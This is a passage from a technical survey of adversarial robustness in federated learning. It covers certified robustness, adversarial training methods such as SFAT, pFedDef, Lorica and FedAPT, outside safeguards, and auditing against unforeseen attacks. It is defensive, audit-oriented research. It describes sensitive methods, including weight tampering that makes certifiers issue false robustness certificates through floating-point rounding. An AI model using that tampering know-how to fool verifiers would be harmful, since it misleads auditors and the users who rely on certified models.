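In *Certifiably-Robust Federated Adversarial Learning via Randomized Smoothing* (2021), Chen, Goldhahn and colleagues presented what they describe as the first work on certified robustness to evasion in federated learning. They simulated 1,000 devices with 500 CIFAR-10 images each and sampled 10% of the devices per round. The devices trained on adversarial examples made against the smoothed model. Certified accuracy was slightly lower than with centralized training. Drawing half of each device's images from a single class made no noticeable difference.

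That is encouraging but limited evidence about non-IID data. The other half of each device's images covered all the remaining classes evenly, and real clients' data can differ much more. CIFAR-10 also has only 50,000 training images, so 1,000 devices with 500 each must have held many of the same images.

In *Certified Robustness in Federated Learning*, Alfarra, Pérez and colleagues (2022) studied when clients gain from training together. They divided CIFAR-10 among 4, 10 or 20 clients and certified the models against rotation. Federated training improved robustness by more than 20% with 10 or 20 clients, but with 4, each client had enough data to train a robust model alone.

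Randomized smoothing can certify a prediction against rotations by turning the image at random instead of adding noise to its pixels. If the angles are drawn evenly between $-\sigma$ and $\sigma$, the prediction can't change for rotations of less than $\sigma(p_A-p_B)$, where $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the probabilities of the top two labels. With $\sigma=10$ degrees and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, that limit is 8 degrees.

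Personalisation also improved robustness. In one test, ten clients trained a shared model without preparing it for noise or rotation, and then each adapted its copy to the change it needed to handle. For small $\sigma$, the adapted models were clearly more robust than models that clients had trained alone with the same preparation. For larger $\sigma$, the two kinds of model were about equally robust with 10 clients, but the adapted models were again more robust with 100. A hospital might therefore be able to add a certificate to a shared model without asking the whole federation to retrain.

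All clients in these experiments had similar data. Alfarra and colleagues chose this split because it favours local training. Their case for federation may be even stronger with non-IID data, but they left that for later work. They found a much larger gap between the best and worst clients when each trained alone.

Some of their comparisons use the average certified radius, which *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (2024) criticizes. The average can favor a model that leaves most inputs without any guarantee. For example, a model that certifies five inputs at 0.3 each has an average radius of 0.30, while a model that certifies two inputs at 0.9 and three at 0 has an average of 0.36. Clients should instead count the inputs that the model classifies correctly and certifies at radii fixed in advance, including zero.

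Later evidence on this question is thin. In 2025, Qi and colleagues still cited the 2021 study as the example of certified defence against adversarial examples in federated learning. Newer federated work often certifies something else:

- *CARVY-FL* (2026) reports "certified accuracy", but means the accuracy guaranteed when up to a given number of clients are malicious during training. The survey *Federated Learning for Generalization, Robustness, Fairness* (2023) uses "certified robustness" in a similar sense, for predictions that stay the same when malicious clients alter their training data.
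- *Monotonicity Under Federated Aggregation* (2026) describes a certificate that a server can compute without client data. It concerns whether the output moves in the required direction when an input rises, and doesn't cover the worst case.
- *Certified Uncertainty Propagation in One-Shot Federated Bayesian Models via Posterior Event Transport* (2026) bounds the probability that an averaged model is safe. It checks combinations of the clients' models after averaging, because local guarantees can't simply be pooled.

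The last point also applies to evasion. Certificates for the clients' own models do not guarantee that the global model is robust, so the auditor has to certify the model that people will use.

### What a certificate doesn't cover

A certificate guarantees that a prediction is stable, but the prediction may still be wrong. Brau and colleagues point out that a model can have a large certified radius around an input it is confidently wrong about. Only certified accuracy takes the correct label into account.

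The guarantee also covers only one kind of change. An $\ell_2$ radius of 0.32 gives no useful guarantee against a sticker, crop or rotation that changes thousands of pixel values at once, and the rotation certificate doesn't cover added noise. For text, these radii don't correspond to edits that readers would recognise as small, so an auditor can't convert one into a limit on the number of changed words.

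Some inputs get a certified radius of zero, which means they have no robustness guarantee but doesn't prove that an attack exists. On smoothed models, Jung and Szyller found an average radius of 0.449 for ordinary examples and 0.061 for canaries. With CROWN-IBP, about 4.6% of the canaries had no certified radius. PGD never restored a canary inside its certified radius, so these tests found no false certificates. The canaries' small radii are partly a result of their false labels, but ordinary inputs with a radius near zero deserve a closer look, and their number belongs in the audit report.

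Most proofs assume exact arithmetic, but computers round. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives the example of $2^{24}+1-2^{24}$, which comes to 1 in double precision and 0 in single precision. The order of operations also affects the result, and it can differ between chips. The paper describes networks built to behave normally in theory but change their predictions in a particular computing environment. These networks misled every verifier tested.

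It is less clear how much rounding errors matter for a model that nobody has tampered with. In *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022) exploited rounding to break as many as 15% of one neural network's certificates. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) found false certificates for three normally trained models, but only at radii of about 0.000002 or less, which are far too small to matter. A search among ordinary 8-bit images found none at the usual radii.

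The result changed when Murray altered the weights by adding a huge constant in one layer and subtracting it in the next. This leaves a network unchanged in exact arithmetic but greatly increases its rounding errors. A digit classifier altered this way kept 98.33% accuracy, and the certifier still approved 9,549 of 10,000 test images, but at least 24 of those certificates were false. For a CIFAR-10 model, at least 370 certificates (7.9%) were false.

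Federated models are more exposed than most to tampering that produces false certificates, because many parties contribute to the weights. Compressed models also need care. Murray found false certificates even for unaltered models, and with 16-bit numbers these occurred at radii of up to 0.009, thousands of times larger than with 32-bit numbers. Murray's certifier adds a proven allowance for rounding and still takes only milliseconds per input, but it covers a limited class of networks. Where no such tool supports the model, the auditor should certify the exact file that will be deployed, in the number format it uses, and attack a sample of the certified inputs on the devices that will run it.

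## Repairing a model that fails

Developers whose model fails an audit can retrain it on adversarial examples, give each client its own robust version, filter the inputs, add checks outside the model, limit what the model decides, or cancel the release. Retraining takes the most computation and usually lowers clean accuracy, while outside checks take staff time and slow the product down. Randomized smoothing adds a robustness guarantee but needs many predictions per input.

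Most of the evidence on repair concerns retraining. Xiong and colleagues claim that adversarial training is the only defence that has worked against evasion in federated learning so far. The auditor should hold back some fresh inputs before any repair starts, because developers who keep tuning a model against the same test inputs can raise its score without making it more robust.

### Federated adversarial training

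Zizzo and colleagues first combined adversarial training with federated averaging in *FAT* (2020). One round runs like this:

1. The server sends the current global model to the clients.
2. Each client runs PGD on a batch of its own inputs, using its local copy of the model.
3. The client keeps the correct labels and adjusts its weights to lower the loss on the altered inputs. Some versions mix in unaltered inputs.
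4. The client attacks its next batch with the adjusted weights, and continues until it has made the agreed number of passes through its data.
5. The server averages the clients' weights, as in ordinary federated averaging.

Together, the clients minimise

$$\sum_k\frac{n_k}{n}F_k^{\text{adv}}(w),\qquad F_k^{\text{adv}}(w)=\frac1{n_k}\sum_{i=1}^{n_k}\max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\varepsilon}L(w,x_i+\delta_i,y_i),$$

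where $F_k^{\text{adv}}$ is the average loss on client $k$'s inputs after an attack. No inputs leave the clients, and the server does nothing new.

Federated adversarial training usually produces a worse model than central adversarial training. Zhu, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Combating Exacerbated Heterogeneity for Robust Models in Federated Learning*, write that Zizzo and colleagues found a large gap between the two, especially on non-IID data. When Zhu, Yao and colleagues ran their own CIFAR-10 test with five clients, the federated model's robust accuracy also fell late in training. Developers who have already trained this way can therefore start by attacking the saved models from earlier rounds and keeping the most robust one, which requires no retraining.

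### Why local attacks push client models apart

Suppose one client has only pictures of cats and dogs, and another has only ships and trucks. At the first client, PGD will mostly make the local model mistake cats for dogs, so training on those examples strengthens the boundary between those two classes. The same happens with ships and trucks at the second client. Neither client trains against attacks that make the model mistake a cat for a truck, but an attacker can use them on the finished model.

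*FedAPT* (Zhai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of 100 classes divided among ten clients, ten each. One client can train on 45 pairs of classes, so all ten together cover 450 of the 4,950 possible pairs, or about 9%.

Ordinary federated learning has a similar problem, since each client's training favours its own data. Adversarial training makes it worse because each client crafts its examples on a model that already leans towards its own data, then trains on them. Zhu and colleagues measured the average distance between each client's weights and the global weights, which they call client drift, and found that it grew as they made the training attack stronger. They present drift as the likely cause of the lost robustness, but the two could be correlated for another reason.

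### Changing how much each client counts

Zhu and colleagues' remedy, Slack Federated Adversarial Training (SFAT), changes only the averaging step. Each client reports its adversarial loss along with its weights. The server multiplies each loss by the client's share of the data, picks the clients with the lowest results, and counts them more heavily:

$$w=\frac{\sum_k P_k n_k w_k}{\sum_k P_k n_k},\qquad P_k=\begin{cases}\dfrac{1+\alpha}{1-\alpha}&\text{for the selected clients}\\[4pt]1&\text{for the rest.}\end{cases}$$

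With $\alpha=1/11$, a selected client counts 1.2 times as much as an unselected client with the same amount of data. If the server selects one of five clients with equal amounts of data, that client's share of the average rises from 20% to 23.1%, and the others fall to 19.2% each.

That small change helped on non-IID CIFAR-10:

| Method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under 20-step PGD | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
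|---|---|---|---|
| Federated adversarial training | 58.13% | 32.56% | 29.17% |
| SFAT | 63.36% | 37.14% | 31.66% |

The repair raises robust accuracy by 4.6 points under PGD but by 2.5 under AutoAttack, so testing with PGD alone would make it look almost twice as effective. Under AutoAttack, SFAT gained 2.3 points on SVHN and only 0.2 on CIFAR-100.

Simpler changes helped about as much. With Scaffold, an existing method that corrects client updates for drift, federated adversarial training reached 31.03% accuracy under AutoAttack without SFAT and 33.32% with it. In a separate comparison, switching the clients' local training to MART raised accuracy under PGD from 32.58% to 36.27%. Developers can combine all of these methods.

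One worry about SFAT, for anyone concerned with the worst client, is that it gives less influence to clients with a high adversarial loss, who may most need protection. Suppose two clients contribute 0.4 and 0.6 to the total loss of 1.0. With $\alpha=1/11$, the reweighted total is $\frac{12}{11}\times0.4+\frac{10}{11}\times0.6\approx0.98$, so training minimises a total that understates the second client's loss.

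Zhu and colleagues also tried the reverse, giving high-loss clients more weight, and the model got worse. In one run they checked, the selected client changed over time, so no client was permanently favoured. But a dishonest client could report a low loss to gain influence. Their convergence proof for the federated case also does not establish whether SFAT converges faster than the plain method. An auditor should compare every client's score before and after this repair.

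### Robust personalised models

pFedDef, the defence that Kim and colleagues proposed against attacks between clients, combines adversarial training with FedEM's personalised models. The clients train FedEM's three component models on a mix of clean and adversarial inputs. The paper's abstract advertises a 60% relative gain in robustness to internal attacks. These are the CIFAR-10 results behind it, with 40 clients and 10-step PGD:

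| Method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under internal attack | Accuracy under external attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federated adversarial training | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.77 |
| pFedDef | 0.66 | 0.48 | 0.62 |

The gain is 0.18, which is 60% of 0.30. On 1,000 images, pFedDef gets 180 more right when another client attacks, 140 fewer right when nobody attacks, and 150 fewer right when an outsider attacks. Counting only correct answers, pFedDef comes out ahead of the shared model if other clients attack more than about 44% of all inputs. (An error that an attacker chose can do far more damage than an ordinary one, so this doesn't settle the matter.)

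Clean accuracy doesn't always fall. On CelebA, a set of face photographs, both methods scored 0.78 on clean images, and pFedDef raised accuracy under internal attack from 0.18 to 0.35. On fake news, it raised clean accuracy from 0.61 to 0.79 and accuracy under internal attack from 0.00 to 0.52.

The comparison also mixes white-box attacks on the shared model with grey-box attacks on pFedDef. Part of the gain therefore comes from hiding the victim's model, and would disappear if someone copied the weights from the victim's phone. An auditor should also run a white-box attack on each personalised model, using AutoAttack and several random starts instead of a single 10-step PGD.

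A simpler repair is to let each client continue training the shared, adversarially trained model on local data. When Kim and colleagues did this, the models became about as robust to internal attacks as pFedDef's, but their clean accuracy eventually fell as they overfitted. Developers could try this first, since it needs no new federated training.

### Tuning a small part of a large model

Many clients can't retrain a large model in full. Lorica, the method of Qi and colleagues, starts from a pretrained image model and leaves its weights $W$ unchanged. It adds the product of two thin matrices, so that each layer uses

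$$W+AB,$$

where $A$ is fixed and the client trains only $B$. For a layer with 768 inputs and 768 outputs and an inner size of 4, $W$ has 589,824 entries and $B$ has 3,072.

In the first phase, clients train $B$ and a personal final layer on adversarial examples. They send only $B$ to the server, which returns one average over all clients and another over clients with similar updates. In the second phase, each client retrains a few layers on clean data to recover accuracy. The software chooses layers whose retraining should improve clean accuracy without much loss of robustness.

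Qi and colleagues tested Lorica on CIFAR-10 with 15 clients and the ViT-B model. SparseFool changes only a few pixels, and PAP prepares its changes on the public pretrained model, without using the clients' tuned weights.

| Method | Clean | FGSM | PGD | SparseFool | PAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federated averaging with PGD training | 39.25% | 45.89% | 42.50% | 48.02% | 44.12% |
| Federated averaging with TRADES | 50.12% | 45.04% | 43.39% | 45.71% | 43.56% |
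| Lorica | 60.83% | 54.26% | 57.52% | 54.05% | 53.18% |

The paper's headline gains, 55.0% in clean accuracy and 35.3% in robustness, are relative improvements over the first row, a poor baseline whose scores under attack are impossible if an attacker may leave an input unchanged. Lorica's gains over TRADES are still large, at 10.7 points on clean images and 14.1 under PGD.

Lorica's row has two of the warning signs of a faulty test. One-step FGSM lowered accuracy more than PGD did, and PAP lowered it the most without access to the tuned weights. Different limits on how much each attack could change an image might explain PAP's result, but an auditor would have to check. The attacks also didn't include AutoAttack. If a real attacker can choose among these four attacks for each image, robust accuracy is at most 53.18% and probably lower.

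The data were also fairly similar across clients. Qi and colleagues controlled how uneven the data were with a Dirichlet parameter, where smaller values mean more uneven data. They used 10 in the main test and at least 3 in the others, while some federated learning studies use 0.1.

FedAPT, by Zhai and colleagues, tunes even less. It works with CLIP, which classifies an image by comparing it with captions such as "a photo of a cat". Prompt tuning leaves CLIP unchanged and trains a few extra vectors that are fed in with the caption or the image. In FedAPT, the server also averages numerical descriptions of all the clients' class names into a "beacon". A small network uses the beacon to produce the image prompts, so each client trains with some information about classes missing from its own data.

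Zhai and colleagues trained models on ImageNet using FedAPT and five other prompt-tuning methods, with ten different classes per client. Under 100-step PGD, FedAPT had 28.36% accuracy, compared with 19.60% for the best of the other methods. Under the C&W attack, the figures were 15.63% and 4.44%. They report that FedAPT also had the highest clean accuracy of the six, but show those results only in a plot, without exact figures.

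The stated perturbation budget was 1/255, which is one brightness step and an eighth of the budget usually tested. Even so, the model's accuracy under C&W was little more than half its accuracy under PGD. The usual form of C&W penalises large changes but doesn't cap them, so an auditor should check that its changes stayed within the budget before comparing the two.

FedAPT's beacon seems to account for a small part of the improvement, because removing it lowered accuracy under PGD attacks by an average of 1.83 points across 11 datasets. FedAPT's lead disappeared when Zhai and colleagues gave one client all 1,000 classes. FedAPT is therefore worth considering for federations whose members hold different classes, but there is little reason to use it elsewhere.

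### Sharing some training data

If uneven data across clients cause the failure, the clients can train on some common examples. In *Studying Various Activation Functions and Non-IID Data for Machine Learning Model Robustness*, Dang, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2025) set aside 1,000 CIFAR-10 images per class as a common pool. They divided the rest among five clients, with two classes each, and gave every client part of the pool. The clients then trained on PGD examples, noisy images and slightly softened labels.

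| Share of the pool | Shared images per class | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 26.67% | 24.54% |
| 10% | 100 | 62.40% | 50.92% |
| 40% | 400 | 70.09% | 54.79% |
| 100% | 1,000 | 73.77% | 56.16% |

The first 100 images per class brought most of the benefit. This helps federations that can share only a little data, but how much counts as a little depends on the size of the clients. At the 40% setting, the 4,000 shared images made up a third of each client's training data.

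The robust accuracy of 54.79% is much weaker evidence than it looks. FGSM takes only one step, and Dang and colleagues added random noise to the test images after the attack. The noise typically changed each value by about 0.1, while the attack could change it by at most 0.031, so the noise could easily disrupt the attack. A fair test would average gradients over many random draws of the noise.

Other results in the paper support the same conclusion. With ten clients and IID data, the model had 66.23% clean accuracy and 77% accuracy under PGD, although an attack shouldn't raise the accuracy of the model it targets.

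Sharing data helped less in a longer run with ten clients and two classes each, where it gained about 10 points instead of 30. The model's accuracy under FGSM was 54% without any shared data and 63.97% with half the pool. Dang and colleagues also report 68.52% accuracy on clean images, compared with 64.69% for CalFAT, a method that adjusts class scores for uneven labels. CalFAT doesn't rely on shared images, so the comparison can't show which method is better for a federation that forbids sharing.

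The shared images in this experiment came from the same dataset as the clients' own. Hospitals would need patients' consent to share their scans, or would have to use a public dataset or synthetic scans, and scans from elsewhere might help less. REVERB-FL's reserve set raised the same privacy problem. The auditor can't reuse any of the shared images as test inputs.

### Matrix decomposition and input filters

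Xiong and colleagues argue that adversarial training takes a lot of computation and protects only against the kinds of attack used in training. They propose a defence based on matrix decomposition, meant to be efficient enough for clients to run locally. It builds on the idea that robustness gained through adversarial training can transfer between models.

Matrix decomposition splits a grid of numbers into a sum of simpler patterns. One way to use it against evasion is to filter images, keeping the strongest patterns and dropping the rest. Take a patch of four pixels, all with brightness 10, and an attack that changes them to

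$$\begin{pmatrix}11&9\\9&11\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}10&10\\10&10\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

A filter that keeps only the strongest pattern restores the original patch exactly. But if the attacker adds 1 to every pixel, the altered patch is a single strong pattern, so the filter leaves it unchanged.

An attacker who knows about an input filter can hide the adversarial change in the patterns that the filter keeps. Any test of the filter therefore has to attack the filter and the model together. A filter hasn't passed an audit if it was tested only on adversarial examples made for the unprotected model.

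### What the repairs cost

In Kim and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, the undefended shared model had 93% clean accuracy, the adversarially trained one had 80%, and pFedDef had 66%. At those rates, the adversarially trained model would make 1,300 more errors than the undefended one on 10,000 ordinary inputs. Developers can adjust the trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness to some extent. When Qi and colleagues raised the strength setting of Lorica's training attack from 10 to 15, accuracy under PGD rose from 57.52% to 59.12% and clean accuracy fell from 60.83% to 57.37%. That change would probably be a poor choice for a photo album, but it might be worthwhile for a fraud detector under constant attack.

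Adversarial training also multiplies the computing load. With 10-step PGD, a client makes ten forward and backward passes to alter a batch and one more to train on it, while ordinary training needs only one. Clients can save time by altering only some of their inputs or by reusing adversarial examples for several rounds, but the reused examples were made for an older version of the model.

pFedDef shifts work from weak devices to strong ones with similar data. Suppose two such clients have 1,000 examples each, and the federation wants half of all examples to be adversarial. One client can't make any, and the other can alter up to 700. If the stronger client altered only half of its own data, 25% of the total would be adversarial. By using its spare capacity, it raises that to 35%. In Kim and colleagues' simulations, this helped most when few clients had computing power to spare, and clean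 accuracy stayed about the same. The strong clients pay for it in time and electricity.

Lorica trains only a small number of weights, but PGD still has to run through the whole model, which limits how much computing Lorica saves. On a Jetson AGX Orin, one pass through the training data with ViT-B took 800 seconds, down from 1,130, and memory use fell from 4.86 to 2.73 GB.

The savings in communication are much larger. ViT-B has about 85 million trainable weights. At four bytes per weight, a client that trained them all would upload 339 MB per round, or about 17 GB over 50 rounds. Uploading only the tuned part, reported as 1.04 million weights, would reduce the 50-round total to about 208 MB. pFedDef instead increases communication, since clients train and send three component models.

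Average accuracy can hide clients who gain nothing. On fake news, pFedDef's average accuracy under internal attack was 0.52, with a standard deviation of 0.32 between clients, so some clients must have had very little protection. Lorica, like SFAT, can disadvantage unusual clients. Lorica's server gives less weight to updates far from the others and may discard the most distant ones as suspected attacks, so a hospital with an unusual scanner could lose its influence on the model. The hospital's own final layer may make up for some of the loss, but the hospital would need to test the model on its own scans to find out.

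### Safeguards outside the model

Developers can slow query attacks by keeping future versions of the model on a server, hiding the class scores and capping the number of queries. If an attack needs 1,000 queries and each account can make 100 a day, the attack takes ten days with one account or one day with ten. These limits do nothing against attacks that use a surrogate trained on similar data. They also require users to send their private inputs to the server, which federated learning is often meant to avoid.

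Limiting access also cannot keep the failed model from clients who already have it. If the developers repair that model by training it further, adversarial examples made on the old version may still work on the new one, so the repeat audit should include them.

With a second signal, no important action depends on the model's answer alone. A bank could require a confirmed device as well as a normal-looking transaction. If attackers get past the model 60% of the time and the device check 5% of the time, and the two failures are independent, they get past both 3% of the time. If everyone who can fool the device check can also fool the model, the figure is 5%. A second federated model is a poor second signal, because adversarial examples transferred almost perfectly between such models in Li and colleagues' experiments.

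Human review works best when cases are selected by what is at stake. Adversarial examples can produce very confident errors, as in the digit experiment by Goodfellow and colleagues, so the many products that send only low-confidence cases to a person can miss them. A better rule might be to send a reviewer every payment above a certain amount, plus a random sample of the rest.

If a service handles 10,000 cases a day and people review 2% of them for three minutes each, the reviews take ten hours of work a day. Reviewers should give their own answer before they see the model's, since people tend to go along with a machine that is usually right. They also need information that the attacker can't alter, because someone who sees only a convincing forged invoice may make the same mistake as the model.

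Narrowing how the model is used can take less work than these repairs. A hospital could accept scans only from its own scanners, so an outsider would have to break into the hospital's systems to alter one. It could also let the model move urgent scans to the top of a radiologist's list but not clear any scan as normal. A successful attack might then delay a diagnosis, but a radiologist would still look at the scan. Developers can also exclude a class or a group of clients for which the model fails, as long as the product reliably recognises those cases and handles them another way.

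An auditor should test these safeguards as part of the whole process, with the same attacker as before, and record how many attacks lead to a harmful action, how many legitimate cases the safeguards delay, and what happens when the reviewers are busy.

### Matching the remedy to the failure

The developers should keep the failed model's results for comparison and run the same attacks on the repaired model under the same limits. The repair succeeds only if it improves on those results while keeping clean accuracy and the worst client's performance at an acceptable level.

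| What failed | Remedy to try first | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| The shared model fails under white-box attack at most clients | Federated adversarial training; then Scaffold, MART or SFAT if data are non-IID | Clean accuracy and the full set of attacks at every client, combined input by input |
| Clients can fool each other, but outsiders rarely succeed | Further local training of an adversarially trained model; pFedDef if that isn't enough | Attacks by single clients and small groups; white-box attacks on each personalised model |
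| A few clients do much worse than the rest | Local adversarial tuning for those clients; avoid rules that reduce their influence | Clean and robust accuracy for each client, with intervals for small ones |
| Classes that only a few clients hold are easy to attack | A small set of common training examples; FedAPT for CLIP models | Attacks towards every other class, on images that nobody shared or trained on |
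| Devices are too weak for full adversarial training | Tuning a small part of the model; moving work to stronger clients with similar data | The released file on each type of device; separate scores for weak and strong devices |
| Outsiders succeed by sending many queries | Query limits and fewer details in the output | Attacks that use only labels, several accounts or a surrogate |
| An input filter or detector fails against an attacker who knows about it | Adversarial training of the model itself; keep the filter only as an extra | The model with and without the filter, using attacks designed for both |
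| Robust accuracy stays too low after retraining | A second signal, human review or a narrower use | Attacks on the whole process, including the second signal and the reviewers |

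## Testing against unknown attackers before and after release

Adversarial training works best against the kinds of change that developers included in it, but attackers can use others. In *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025) trained a CIFAR-10 model against attacks with an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5. The model's accuracy was 69.7% under those attacks but 2.08% under StAdv, an attack that bends the picture slightly by moving its pixels.

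An auditor can roughly estimate a model's accuracy under future attacks by withholding some existing attacks from the developers until the model is finished, then testing the model against them. The developers can't prepare for these held-out attacks, just as they can't prepare for attacks that don't exist yet.

### Why protection may not carry over

Bending a picture can change its pixel values a lot even if a person hardly notices. When a sharp black-and-white edge moves sideways by one pixel, some pixel values change from 0 to 1. A single such change exceeds an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5, so training within that budget never included the bent picture.

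Training against one kind of attack can also undo protection against another. When Dai and her co-authors tuned their model on StAdv alone, its accuracy rose to 54.5% under StAdv but fell from 69.7% to 45.45% under the $\ell_2$ attack. They then tuned it on an $\ell_\infty$ attack, and its accuracy under StAdv dropped back to 11.17%.

OpenAI's *Testing robustness against unforeseen adversaries* (2019) describes a model that at first became more robust to both $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_1$ attacks when trained against $\ell_\infty$ attacks. With stronger training, its robustness to $\ell_1$ attacks fell while its robustness to $\ell_\infty$ attacks stayed about the same. Developers who tested only against $\ell_\infty$ attacks would have missed the drop.

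Training against one kind of attack can help against another without the reverse being true. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization*, briefly fine-tuned an $\ell_\infty$-trained model on one further attack at a time. Training on norm-limited attacks helped against most attacks that imitate effects such as snow, fog or blur, but training on most of those imitation attacks made the model weaker against norm-limited attacks.

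### UAR and ImageNet-UA

Researchers began to measure this systematically in 2019. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, ran 32 attacks of five types and concluded that testers need a wide range of perturbation sizes to tell whether robustness carries over. OpenAI then proposed a score called UAR (Unforeseen Attack Robustness), which compares a model with others that had adversarial training against the attack in question. For an attack $A$ at several sizes $\varepsilon_k$,

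$$\text{UAR}(A)=100\times\frac{\sum_k \text{Acc}(A,\varepsilon_k,M)}{\sum_k \text{Acc}(A,\varepsilon_k,M_A)},$$

where $M$ is the model under test and $M_A$ stands for the models trained against $A$. Suppose $M$ keeps 60%, 40% and 20% accuracy at three sizes, and the specially trained models keep 80%, 70% and 50%. The UAR is $100\times120/200=60$. It would also be 60 if all six accuracies were half as high, so UAR shows how much a model loses by not knowing the attack but not how many inputs it gets right.

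OpenAI also found that an attack uses all of a large budget only against a strong defence. Images altered to attack an undefended model can look harmless, while those altered to attack a robust model can become unrecognisable. People should check that the labels still fit the images that the attack produced against the release candidate.

Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, built a benchmark called ImageNet-UA, which a 2023 version of the paper expanded to nineteen attacks outside the usual norms. Each attack has the form

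$$x_{\text{adv}}=A(x,\delta),\qquad \|\delta\|\le\varepsilon .$$

Here $\delta$ controls the settings of an effect instead of being added to the pixels, and PGD searches for the most damaging settings. In the Snow attack, for instance, $\delta$ sets the intensity of individual snowflakes.

Eight of the attacks form the main test. Snow and Wood draw snowflakes or wood-grain rings over the picture. Gabor covers it with striped noise, and Kaleidoscope with coloured polygons. Glitch shifts the colours in horizontal bars, Pixel makes the image blocky, Elastic warps it, and JPEG alters its compressed form. The benchmark's score, UA2, is the average accuracy over these eight attacks:

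$$\text{UA2}=\frac18\sum_{A}\text{Acc}(A,\varepsilon_A,M).$$

The developers of a defence may not train on any of the eight, but they can use the other eleven to tune it. These were some of the results on ImageNet:

| Model and training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under $\ell_\infty$ PGD (4/255) | UA2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 76.1% | 0.0% | 1.6% |
| ResNet-50, $\ell_\infty$ adversarial (8/255) | 54.5% | 38.9% | 10.0% |
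| ResNet-50, $\ell_2$ adversarial (budget 5) | 56.1% | 34.1% | 13.9% |
| ConvNeXt-base, $\ell_\infty$ adversarial (4/255) | 76.1% | 58.0% | 22.3% |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large, ordinary | 87.3% | 0.0% | 19.2% |
| DINOv2, large-scale pretraining | 86.1% | 15.3% | 27.7% |

ConvNeXt-V2-large's accuracy fell to zero under ordinary PGD, yet its UA2 was nearly twice that of the ResNet-50 with $\ell_\infty$ training, so neither score can replace the other. DINOv2's result also suggests that a federation starting from a pretrained model should compare several such models first, although further training by the clients could change the ranking.

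Kaufmann and colleagues recommend $\ell_2$ training as a baseline because it beat $\ell_\infty$ training, with an average accuracy of 13.9% against 10.0% across eight attacks. That lead comes entirely from the JPEG attack, under which the $\ell_2$-trained ResNet-50 kept 39.7% accuracy and the $\ell_\infty$-trained one kept 6.9%. Over the other seven attacks, they averaged 10.2% and 10.4%, a difference too small to act on.

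The average also overstates accuracy against an attacker who can choose among the attacks. ConvNeXt-base kept 47.9% accuracy under Wood but only 2.5% under Kaleidoscope, so its accuracy against an attacker who can use either is at most 2.5%. An auditor should report accuracy under each held-out attack separately, along with a combined figure that counts an input as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under every attack, as with ordinary attacks.

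PixMix mixes training images with other pictures. On CIFAR-10, adding it to $\ell_\infty$ training at 4/255 raised UA2 from 37.3% to 45.1% and clean accuracy from 89.3% to 91.4%. Clients could probably handle the added computation, since PixMix itself involves no attacks.

### Recent work on several attacks at once

Models still do badly when the attacker can choose among many kinds of change. Dai and colleagues tested an $\ell_2$-trained CIFAR-10 model against twelve attacks, including the eight from ImageNet-UA. Its accuracy averaged 44.25% across the attacks, but it classified only 0.10% of the images correctly under every attack. Talluri cites a similar result from a 2023 benchmark of 16 models, in which accuracy under the worst attack was below random guessing.

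Dai and colleagues then added a penalty to training that discourages an attack from moving the model's class scores far. Their reasoning starts from a bound on the difference between a model's average losses under two attacks:

$$\mathcal L_1-\mathcal L_2\le c\,(\bar d_1+\bar d_2)+D .$$

Here $\bar d_1$ and $\bar d_2$ are the largest distances the two attacks can move the logits, averaged over the inputs. The constant $c$ limits how fast the loss changes with the logits, and $D$ allows for the limited number of inputs. The penalty shrinks the distance for the attack the developers know. They can't measure the distance for an unknown attack, so the bound gives no guarantee for that attack.

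In practice, the penalty raised an $\ell_2$-trained model's accuracy under StAdv from 2.08% to 48.23%, even though its training still hadn't included StAdv. Clean accuracy fell from 91.17% to 89.43%. In the test with twelve attacks, a milder penalty raised the share of images classified correctly under every attack from 0.10% to 5.94%, which is a large relative gain but still a very poor result.

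Training against many attacks at once takes a lot of computation. Wang and colleagues reduced this by using only one attack per training step. Their software chose the attack based on how much each one had recently helped or harmed the others. On CIFAR-10 with 21 attacks, average robust accuracy rose from 33.51% to 51.79%. A method that ran all 21 attacks at every step reached 52.07% and took about 20 times as long.

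These gains are weak evidence of robustness to unknown attacks, because the model had trained on every attack in the final test. In a smaller experiment, Wang and colleagues added attacks to the training in groups. Training on the edge, fog and texture attacks slightly lowered robustness to another group that the model hadn't trained on yet.

### Choosing what to hold back

An auditor should hold back whole families of attack rather than single attacks. OpenAI found that tests with different norms give very similar information, so a model trained against $\ell_\infty$ attacks will probably look good under a held-out $\ell_2$ attack. A warp or a colour change is a better test of robustness to unknown attacks. The auditor might hold back rewording if the developers train a text model on typing errors, or echoes and changes of speed if they train an audio model on added noise. The original labels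 must still be correct for the altered inputs.

A held-out attack can be used for only one audit if the developers see the score and repair the model, because the attack has then become part of development. Developers may already know public attacks such as those in ImageNet-UA, so an auditor can change the attacks' settings or write a private attack. The auditor should also ask the developers which attacks they used for tuning as well as for training.

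A high score on held-out attacks is only modest evidence that a model will withstand new ones, although a low score proves that it has a weakness. Held-out attacks are limited to those somebody has already thought of, and UA2 is calculated as if attackers picked one of eight effects at random. Real attackers look for whatever the defender missed. For example, Kaufmann and colleagues describe online advertisers who alter the pixels of their ads to get past ad blockers trained on the previous generation of ads.

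### Why an audit expires

An audit covers one version of a model and the attacks available at the time. Many federations keep training after release because their clients keep producing data, and each round changes the weights that the auditor tested. The inputs can change too, for example when a hospital buys a new scanner.

A model can also become easier to attack without changing, because attacks improve. For example, Croce and Hein retested published models, with their weights unchanged, using the better attacks in AutoAttack.

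### Clients who undo the protection

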